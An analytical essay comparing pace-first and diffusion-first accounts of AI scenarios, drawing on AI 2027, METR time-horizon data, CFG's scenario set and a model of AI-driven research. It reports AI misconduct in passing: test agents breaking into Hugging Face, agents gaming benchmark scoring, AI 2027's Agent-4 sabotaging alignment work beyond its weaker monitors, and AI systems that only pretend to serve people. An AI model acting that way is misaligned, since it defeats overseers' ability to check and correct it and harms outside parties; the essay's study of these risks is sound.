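# What Drives AI Scenarios: The Pace of Capability Progress or the Speed of Diffusion

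## What capability pace, adoption and diffusion mean

An AI scenario describes how artificial intelligence might develop over a period of years and how that would affect the economy, governments and safety. Scenario writers disagree about what determines the pace, as shown by two works from April 2025, when both teams had access to the same chatbots and coding assistants. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which an American company automates its own research and by the end of 2027 has AI that outdoes humans at every task. "AI as Normal Technology", by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the effects of AI will unfold over decades, much as those of electricity did.

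The two sides later wrote an essay together, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, and found that they agree about a good deal. Both expect AI to spread gradually, industry by industry, until someone builds strong AGI (AI that does virtually everything top humans can do, as well or better, faster and cheaper). They disagree about what would happen after that, and about whether strong AGI will arrive soon. The *AI 2027* team thinks it will more likely than not arrive within the decade, though the essay's three forecasters had by then moved their median dates from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can build it without long contact with the outside world.

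Capability pace is how fast the best AI systems gain the ability to do new or harder tasks, whether or not anyone uses them. Adoption means that people or firms start to use a technology, and the intensity of adoption is how much of their work they do with it. Diffusion is the wider process by which a technology spreads through an economy, including the reorganisation of work needed to benefit from it. Adoption can be wide while its intensity is very low. Narayanan, in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, puts the share of American adults who use generative AI at about 40%, but the share of working hours spent using it at only 0.5 to 3.5%.

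In the pace-first account, capability pace decides most of what matters in the outcome, while in the diffusion-first account, adoption, organisations and institutions do.

### One chain from research to society

Both accounts fit on a single causal chain that runs from research inputs to effects on society. Narayanan supplies the four links in between, each with its own measure.

| Link | Example from software | Usual yardstick |
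|---|---|---|
| Research inputs | Chips, data, researchers' time | Computing power, spending, headcount |
| Capabilities | A language model that writes working code | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI) |
| Products | A code editor built around the model | Uplift studies, which compare work with and without the tool |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with it | Surveys |
| Reorganisation of work | A firm that redraws jobs and changes how it checks code | Economic indicators |
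| Effects on society | Wages, growth, accidents, shifts of power | Economic and political records |

In the pace-first account, the decisive step is the first one, where research inputs turn into capabilities. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain uses its own model to speed up its research, by 50% at first and threefold by January 2027. Diffusion is slow even in this story. The Defense Department wants OpenBrain's systems, but its procurement rules delay their integration. The delay hardly affects the plot because OpenBrain itself is the most important user of its systems.

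Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the slow steps come after a model gains a capability. Passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because the job is different from answering exam questions. Someone has to turn the model into a reliable product, then users have to learn it, firms have to change how they operate, and sometimes legislators have to change the law. Each step has its own speed limit, and a better model removes few of these limits.

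Later steps in the chain also affect earlier ones. Adoption brings in revenue, which pays for computing power. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and $40 billion of computing costs, so a company in its position could not go on for long without customers or patient investors. Capabilities feed back into research directly when AI systems help to build their successors, which is the research feedback loop. Effects on society lead to public anger, laws and changed priorities inside the companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), documented staff time on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the company's response to that incident.

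The diffusion-first account also relies heavily on another feedback effect, from adoption back to capabilities. Narayanan argues that developers have already got what they can from internet text, and that AI must now learn from real use. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads. If he is right, adoption limits the pace of capability progress, and the feedback loop inside a laboratory will run short of the data it needs. If *AI 2027* is right, that loop can run mostly inside a data centre, without depending on outside adoption. Much of the disagreement is about whether adoption or the laboratory loop has the stronger effect on capabilities.

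### Axes, branch points and master drivers

A scenario set is a group of described futures that an author wants readers to compare, and that differ in a few chosen variables, called axes. One axis might run from gradual to fast progress and another from national rivalry to cooperation, and combining the ends of the two axes gives four futures. A branch point is a decision or event within a scenario after which the story splits.

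*AI 2027* has a branch point rather than an axis for pace. The race ending was written first, and a slowdown ending was added later from roughly the same premises. Making pace an axis treats it as given from the start, while putting a branch point before a slowdown presents it as something people decide.

Scenarios often come with the claim that the speed of progress is the main driver of everything else. A reasonable test of this claim has two parts. Varying the speed of progress across its plausible range should change outcomes more than varying other variables across theirs, and the speed of progress should not itself be mostly a product of those other variables. For example, a train's speed determines when it arrives, but if signals set that speed, the signals better explain any delays.

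Some invented numbers show how the first part works. Suppose a large rise in national income requires AI of a certain ability, which is two to six years off, followed by ten to thirty years of diffusion. Moving capability pace from one end of its range to the other shifts the date by four years, while doing the same with diffusion shifts it by twenty, so diffusion is the better candidate for the main driver. But the main driver of one outcome can be a minor factor in another. In a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, no firm has to reorganise and no customer has to sign up, so diffusion doesn't affect the outcome, which depends on what the agents can do and how well their developer contains them.

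Which factor appears to matter more also depends on how wide a range of values is plausible for each, and people disagree about those ranges. *AI 2027* describes a year of progress from a competent AI research engineer to superhuman AI, but considers it plausible that this progress could be up to five times faster or slower. Accepting so wide a range almost guarantees that capability pace will seem important.

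### Measuring capability pace

Forecasters who see the pace of capability progress as the main driver rely heavily on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart shows the time horizons of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it can complete with a given probability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, calling the chart's underlying benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

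METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks with clear success criteria. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits a curve to the agent's successes. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the agent's chance of success is

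1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster. The person is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would be quicker. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

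Horizons lengthened fast in early 2026. In January the longest was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and measured about twelve hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. She also cautioned against taking the twelve-hour figure literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

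METR has few very long tasks, and for most of those it has estimated the human completion time rather than measured it. Once an agent succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so a small change in the fitted curve changes that length a lot.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes longer and more open-ended tasks. It reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but that work requiring judgement lagged behind coding. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

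The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into a single scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. By Epoch AI's count, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), compared with 6 for models of the older type. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September.

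The two measures roughly agree. Ramez Naam, a critic of both, reports a rule of thumb that a gain of five index points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times, or about once every four months, which is also the doubling time Newsroom America gives for METR's chart.

Newer measurements from inside the companies are higher. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Anthropic let METR examine its records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment's main figure,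 that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. He notes that the acceleration is hard to see in released models alone. Capability pace as defined above includes unreleased systems, so a chart of public models can miss part of it.

Whether that speed-up has a cause of its own matters for the second half of the master-driver test. METR attributed a majority of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the share as about 80%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that, according to the public record, Anthropic was partly catching up with its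 rivals. Outsiders cannot easily settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

All these figures share a weakness. As Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each unit represents an equal improvement, the way each degree Celsius represents an equal rise in temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore far easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If horizons kept doubling at a constant rate past 30 minutes, that constant rate would hide some acceleration in ability.

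Agents also do less well at real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published on their own researchers' use of agents to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He arrived at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting the figure upward, and nine for Google. Extrapolations from the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times higher, whereas METR had expected a gap of up to about tenfold. Agents can handle longer tasks if a lower success rate is acceptable. OpenAI reports that they now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents can therefore often finish tasks that take a person a few hours but still sometimes fail on short ones, which is a problem for anyone trying to build a dependable product.

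In the Asterisk essay, both camps expect AI systems to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, possibly by 2027 or 2028, and both accept that these results will overstate what the systems can do in real jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 more years. The *AI 2027* team thinks the gap between benchmark and job performance is smaller, and counts some benchmarks, especially those built from research engineering tasks, as good evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

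## How scenario sets let speed decide power, governance and risk

*AI 2027* gives each new model that OpenBrain builds a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI help than without it. Most of the plot depends on these multipliers. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the scenario counts as about half of AI progress. The other half comes from adding computing power, which AI help does not speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

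### From Agent-1 to the leaked memo

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | What it can do | Multiplier | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems fast, fails at simple long tasks | 1.5, later 2 | About six months behind |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the top human research engineers | 3 | Steals the model in February |
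| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than the best humans, faster and cheaply | 4 | Struggles to run Agent-2 efficiently |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the research, with some human judgement still useful | 10 | Not stated |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | Dominates AI research | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats any human at AI research, copy for copy | 50 | Still two months behind |

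The multipliers are based on a model of AI doing AI research that already includes some bottlenecks. In March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because coding is just one part of research and the other parts limit the overall pace. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think roughly 50 times faster than people, and a shortage of chips for experiments limits the research multiplier to 50.

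In the scenario, speed begins to concentrate power in the summer of 2027. In July OpenBrain's American rivals release models nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. They ask Washington for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but the company already has the president's support. In August defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. OpenBrain's research lead also prompts the White House to draft a plan to take the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50% and make its lead permanent.

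China's lag has another cause besides the research loop. DeepCent, the story's leading Chinese company, has the stolen Agent-2 but still moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as many chips. If export controls caused that chip gap, trade policy accounts for part of what looks like an effect of speed.

The circle of people who know what is going on shrinks in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the circle at 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government officials, plus several spies. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend). In May the Defense Department requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might blow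 the whistle. Britain's AI Security Institute learns nothing, because OpenBrain had promised to share models before deployment and counts only public release as deployment. In July the public gets Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of a model that OpenBrain has had since March.

As AI research speeds up, the same period of secrecy hides more progress. Four months of secrecy in 2026 would conceal six to eight months' worth of research, while the four months before August 2027 conceal more than four years' worth. But the secrecy itself is a business decision. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. Only the slowness has much to do with the pace of AI progress. If Congress had known about Agent-2 in January, it would have had nine months to debate it.

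The risk of losing control of AI becomes acute between April and September. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, so OpenBrain relies on older models to monitor newer ones, but Agent-3 cannot follow Agent-4's reasoning. Agent-4 ends up with goals OpenBrain did not intend, because its training rewarded success at tasks and OpenBrain could check honesty only in narrow areas. The same training at a slower pace would presumably produce the same flaw, but leave more time to find it.

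OpenBrain's researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Opponents argue that China is two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company, and the story splits into a racing ending and a slowdown ending. By then, fast progress has forced a small group to make a hard choice on weak evidence, but it doesn't determine what they choose.

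### What a lead is worth

A three-month lead is worth three months of ordinary progress when nobody has AI help. If AI speeds up the leader's progress by a multiplier of 10, the same lead is worth 30 months, because the leader did ten months of work in each of the three months it is ahead. In general, a lead is worth its calendar length times the leader's average multiplier over that period.

If the multiplier rises in a straight line between the dates in the table, China's six-month lag in mid-2026 equals about ten months of ordinary research. Its two-month lag equals about three years of ordinary research in August 2027 and about five in September. The lag therefore shrinks by two-thirds in calendar time while growing sixfold in research time, which is why a lead of a few weeks looks decisive to both governments in *AI 2027*.

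These figures count algorithms only. In overall progress, a three-month lead at a multiplier of 10 is worth about 15 months. The figures also assume that there is always more to discover, and the scenario itself gives a counterexample. If ordinary research would hit hard limits after five to ten years, research at a multiplier of 100 would hit them within 18 to 37 days, and a follower at a multiplier of 10 would catch up in six to twelve months. Even a huge lead in research-years can therefore be temporary, and its importance depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible with it before the follower catches up.

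The arithmetic is most sensitive to the assumption about the follower. Suppose two companies are three months apart, neither has AI help, and then the leader's own new model lifts its multiplier to 10. If the follower needs three more months to build an equivalent, the leader gains nine extra months of research in each of those months, and the gap grows from 3 months of research to 30. If the follower gets equally good AI help on the same day, both run at 10 and the gap stays at 3 months of research, which the follower can cover in nine days. The same acceleration makes the lead ten times as large in months of research in the first case, and a tenth as long in calendar time in the second. The outcome depends on how quickly AI help spreads from one developer to another, which is itself a kind of diffusion.

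AI research help can spread through theft, as it does in *AI 2027*. When China steals Agent-2's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up a model), it gets a system that can triple the pace of research. This narrows its gap with OpenBrain, but China cannot steal the chips it would need to run as many copies and experiments, so the gap opens again. By August, China's research runs at 10 times the ordinary pace and OpenBrain's at 25 times, which widens the gap by 15 months of ordinary research every month.

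Open models, whose weights anyone can download, spread AI help without theft. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best of them about four months behind the best models overall. With the multipliers from the story, that delay hardly affects a follower in 2026, when a four-month-old model helps nearly as much as a new one. In September 2027 it leaves the follower with a multiplier of about 8 while the leader has 50. So open models undo a lead while acceleration is mild but do much less to reduce it once acceleration is steep. They also help only those with the computing power to use them. If the leader keeps its best systems to itself, as OpenBrain does, the real delay is longer than a comparison of public models shows.

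The gap between American companies has turned out narrower than in the scenario, which puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals. A follow-up by the same team in early 2026 found that the real leader was at most two months ahead. One reader replied that there may be no overall leader, since each company has concentrated on different things and is ahead in different areas. If so, there is no single lead to multiply.

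### A law that takes two years

Laws fall behind in the same way that followers do. During the two years a law takes to pass, AI research makes two years of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 1, and twenty years at a steady 10. In *AI 2027*, the multiplier rises over time. If a legislator introduces a two-year bill in January 2026, OpenBrain has done about ten years' worth of algorithmic research by September 2027, four months before the bill passes. About 60% of that research happens in the three months up to September. The drafters would have had a fairly good idea of what they were regulating until about June 2027, but almost none by September.

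Governments in the story still do a lot without new statutes. The White House uses executive action to add security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract, tighten chip exports, wiretap employees and, within weeks of the leak, set up the joint committee. At high speed, then, governments can still respond, but power shifts from legislatures to presidents and from open procedures to secret ones.

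A law can also be designed to stay current as capabilities advance. It might require companies to report what their internal systems can do, or set a limit that officials revise on a schedule. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), includes an ending in which an international treaty lets companies develop models up to a capability threshold, and the signatories review the threshold each year and raise it by supermajority. A two-year delay in writing such a treaty would still do harm, but its rules would not be out of date when they took effect. It is unclear whether anyone would agree to one before an emergency. In CFG's story, the emergency is a rogue AI agent that makes about $140,000 from scams and theft, and governments hold a summit on AI security within months.

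### Five scenarios and ten endings

CFG's set, with content running to April 2025, is the clearest attempt to separate speed from power. Its first main axis is whether AI-automated research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off. The second is whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. Each of the five scenarios has two endings.

| Scenario | Starting growth in training compute per year | Where the two endings part |
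|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 times | One giant training run disappoints, or it works and hackers later strip the safeguards from an open rival |
| Big AI | 3 times | Europe builds a competitive company of its own, or it depends on five American firms |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 times | Researchers learn to detect deception in AI, or the models become harder to read |
| Arms race | 3.25 times | China lands troops on Taiwan, or it blockades the island |
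| Take-off | 3.5 times | The AI systems broadly serve people, or they were only pretending to |

Three of these five pairs split for reasons that have little to do with pace. In Arms race, both branches share the same projects, thefts and cyberattacks until July 2028, when they split over a military decision by the Chinese president. In Take-off, capabilities are equally advanced when the branches split in 2030, and the outcome depends on whether earlier safety work succeeded. In Big AI, the branches differ in whether Europe has its own AI company when Washington restricts open models.

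Big AI also shows that power can concentrate without an explosion in research. By early 2026 its companies get a 50% speed-up from their own agents, the same as OpenBrain gets from Agent-1. OpenBrain's multiplier then climbs, while the speed-up in Big AI stays modest because agents speed up engineering but cannot come up with promising hypotheses. Five firms still gain so much control, through their ownership of cloud services, phones and office software and the cost of switching, that they can threaten to leave the European Union and cripple its economy.

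The two Big AI endings don't have exactly the same pace. In its methodology, CFG assigns slower growth in training compute to the ending with the strongest monopoly, reasoning that dominant firms would turn towards selling products. In this case concentration sets the pace, so speed fails the second half of the test for a master driver.

Take-off is the closest of the five to *AI 2027*, but it reaches a different distribution of power, because fast progress leaves dangerous systems in everyone's hands instead of a few. Research inside the leading American and Chinese companies triples in speed at about the same time. The American leader publishes an open model that is five months old, the Chinese company answers two days later, and American officials give up hope of a decisive advantage. Later the Chinese company releases the weights of two superintelligent models. Terrorists use one of the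 open models to make a virus, and a few travellers die before a lockdown stops the outbreak.

Economic growth follows the pace of capability progress much more closely across the set. In Big AI, the ending with a monopoly adds about one percentage point to American growth in 2028. Worldwide growth reaches 7% a year by 2032 in Diplomacy's better ending and double digits in Take-off's. CFG chose these numbers to fit each story, so they are evidence only about its assumptions.

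The scenarios also rest on assumptions beyond the two axes. CFG started with 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make research at least three times faster or whether one developer is a year ahead of the rest, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten futures, and declined to say how likely each was.

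Two of those judgements favour pace. The team discarded arms races without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as a national security priority unless it were improving itself. The set is therefore not evidence that rivalry needs fast progress, because the team excluded the alternative in advance. The set also leaves no room for the diffusion-first account. CFG removed "quick AI uptake" (more than a billion weekly users) from the list because uptake seemed to depend mostly on other things, including capability, competition and safety. It removed job losses because they seemed to depend largely on how autonomous the systems become. Firms in the stories adopt AI at different rates, and in Plateau integrating AI into complex business processes takes years. But slow adoption always accompanies slow progress, and it is never what makes two equally capable worlds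 differ.

### What the official sets vary

The UK Government Office for Science built its AI 2030 scenarios with the same kind of method, morphological analysis, in which analysts list the main uncertainties and look for consistent combinations. Its uncertainties are capability, who owns and can access the systems, safety, how widely people use AI, and geopolitics. Unlike CFG's nine, they include use separately from capability. Two of the five resulting scenarios have AI of middling ability. In one, large technology firms control the systems, businesses automate and workers lose their jobs. In the other, many different actors run AI tools, and the authorities struggle with the volume of crime and misuse. Ownership and use account for most of that difference. Every scenario ends in 2030, so the set leaves out any effect that takes longer to appear.

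The OECD's trajectories to 2030 are narrower. They vary only the progress of AI capabilities, which could stall, slow, continue or accelerate. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts write for governments, gives a similar range, from a slowdown or plateau through continued improvement to a sharp acceleration if AI speeds up AI research. Neither is meant to describe whole futures. Because each range varies only the pace of progress, it has no two scenarios with the same pace to compare, so it can't show what else would change the outcome. A reader who attaches social consequences to each step has adopted the pace-first account without an argument for it.

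The World Economic Forum's 2026 scenarios for jobs come closest to a fair test of the two accounts. They cross the speed of AI advancement with workforce readiness, meaning whether enough people have the skills to work with AI. The same speed can bring opposite results for workers. Fast advancement brings rapid productivity growth and new kinds of work if the workforce is ready, but mass displacement if it isn't, because firms automate faster than people can retrain. With slower advancement, a ready workforce uses AI as an assistant, and an unready one gets patchy gains. The scenarios hold the political background largely constant and barely cover who controls the most capable systems or whether those systems stay under control, so their result for jobs does not apply to the dangers that *AI 2027* is mainly about.

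None of these sets measures how much each variable matters, because their designers choose axes they expect to matter and then write stories that confirm the expectation. The sets are still useful for finding where an outcome changes while pace stays the same. Such comparisons suggest that pace has the most effect on growth and on how much time governments have. It has less effect on concentration, which also depends on chips, ownership and open models, and it determines very little about war.

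### How the story has done so far

A dated, detailed forecast can at least be shown to be wrong. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis has value even when it is unlikely. In February 2026 the AI 2027 team graded its own predictions for 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated the pace of progress relative to the scenario for each prediction, then averaged within categories before averaging across them. They did this so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

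The parts of the score differ a lot. In the scenario, the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the team's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, whereas a company in the scenario was worth that much in June.

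The scenario did worst on the speed-up in AI research, the quantity its story most depends on. Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so that by the end of the year the speed-up was only about where the scenario had started. They did so partly because of a randomised trial by METR, in which experienced open-source developers took longer over tasks when they could use AI tools. A survey of Anthropic's technical staff suggested the opposite, with the median respondent reporting a doubling of coding speed. Even that would speed up research as a whole by much less, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

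Several of these marks have probably gone up since. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, someone replying on behalf of the graders wrote that revenue is now further ahead of the scenario than it was at the time of grading. The reply also attributed the poor mark for research speed-up mostly to a revised estimate of the starting level, and much less to slow growth from there. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic attributes most of a 1.9-fold speed-up in the scores of the company's models to AI's help in research. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026, which is a different quantity. But overall progress should speed up less than algorithmic progress does, so if METR is right about the cause, Anthropic is at or ahead of the scenario's schedule.

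Forecasters in general also overestimated AI's test scores and underestimated its revenue. In a survey on AI in 2025, respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two. A simple version of either account has trouble explaining this, because revenue should have fallen short along with capability if only capability mattered, and should not have beaten the forecasts if customers were slow to respond. However, revenue does not measure how deeply firms have reorganised their work, and a few heavy users can account for much of it. One coding tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

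The social and political predictions are harder to score. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative ones to be on pace, including the claim that AI agents for personal errands would struggle to find users. Several were easy, and they admit that one had already come true when they published it. They were wrong about the gap between companies, and the scenario's concentration of power depends on that gap. Second Thoughts also quotes one of the scenario's authors conceding that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared". A forecast about propaganda has to be right about both what a model can write and whether the writing persuades anyone, and there is no trend line to extend for the second.

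Most of the scenario's political events can't be checked yet, because the theft, the secrecy and the public backlash all fall in 2027. Its authors consider the period up to 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because they could extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. After that, the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound. Accurate predictions for 2025 therefore support the scenario's early steps but are weak evidence for the later ones.

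Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect AI to arrive late without expecting slow gains on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company whose founders expect a slower path.

The scenario's takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027. At the graded pace of 65%, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimate mid-2028 to mid-2030. A two-year takeoff gives rivals more time to copy each improvement and legislators more time to act. In the original story, a bill introduced in January 2026 becomes law a month after superintelligence arrives, but on the revised dates it would become law several months before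 the takeoff begins.

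## AI research done by AI as the source of speed

The takeoff in *AI 2027* happens because OpenBrain's models help to build their successors. Whether a similar takeoff could happen depends on the research feedback loop. AI agents take over research tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, so the developer gets more research done than its human staff could manage alone. The extra research produces better algorithms, which yield a more capable model from the same chips. That model can do more of the next round of research.

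The loop already runs at the largest developers. People dispute whether it is strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff and chips, and the dispute is harder to settle because they use one term for several things. METR (2026) notes that some commentators call any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. AI research could speed up a great deal before recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, where AI systems build better successors with little or no human work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accused Anthropic's risk report of overlooking this possibility.

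The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would certainly set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is not certain, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and the difficulty may rise faster than the machines' ability.

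### A simple model of the loop

Economists have a standard model of research that captures this contest. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let *L* be research effort. Then *A* improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort produces only about 1.6 times as much research progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the percentage growth once the software is twice as good.

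If AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows, even though AI does all the research.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. With λ at 1.2, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and with λ at 0.7 it takes 1.23 times as long. The last column of the table adds a chip shortage to the fast case.

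| Doubling of software quality | Months, λ = 1.2 | Months, λ = 0.7 | Months, λ = 1.2, with chips for experiments running short after the third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 5.2 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Third | 4.5 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
| Fourth | 4.0 | 11.2 | 6.1 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Sixth | 3.0 | 17.0 | 24.5 |
| All six | 26 | 64 | 59 |

With λ at 1.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that the formula fits an infinite number of them into 46 months. No real software improves without limit, so the formula must fail at some point. The follow-up model by Davidson and Houlden therefore includes the distance to the limits of software. It also includes the speed-up on the day AI takes over the research and the diminishing returns to running many AI researchers in parallel.

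The two values of λ are not far apart, and nobody has measured it well enough to rule either out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, think the historical evidence favours the fast case. They argue that research effort has improved AI algorithms quickly enough for a fully automated loop to overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. But in older industries, from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress has required ever more researchers.

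### Chips for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power for their experiments as well as for their own reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training runs of its models, and the other 90% on experiments. If the number of AI researchers grows while the number of chips stays fixed, they end up waiting to run their experiments.

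How much the queue matters depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Suppose it partly can, and research effort depends equally on AI labour and a fixed stock of chips. In the case with λ at 1.2, only the AI labour half of the effort grows with the software, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. Progress would keep accelerating only if chips accounted for less than a sixth of the effort.

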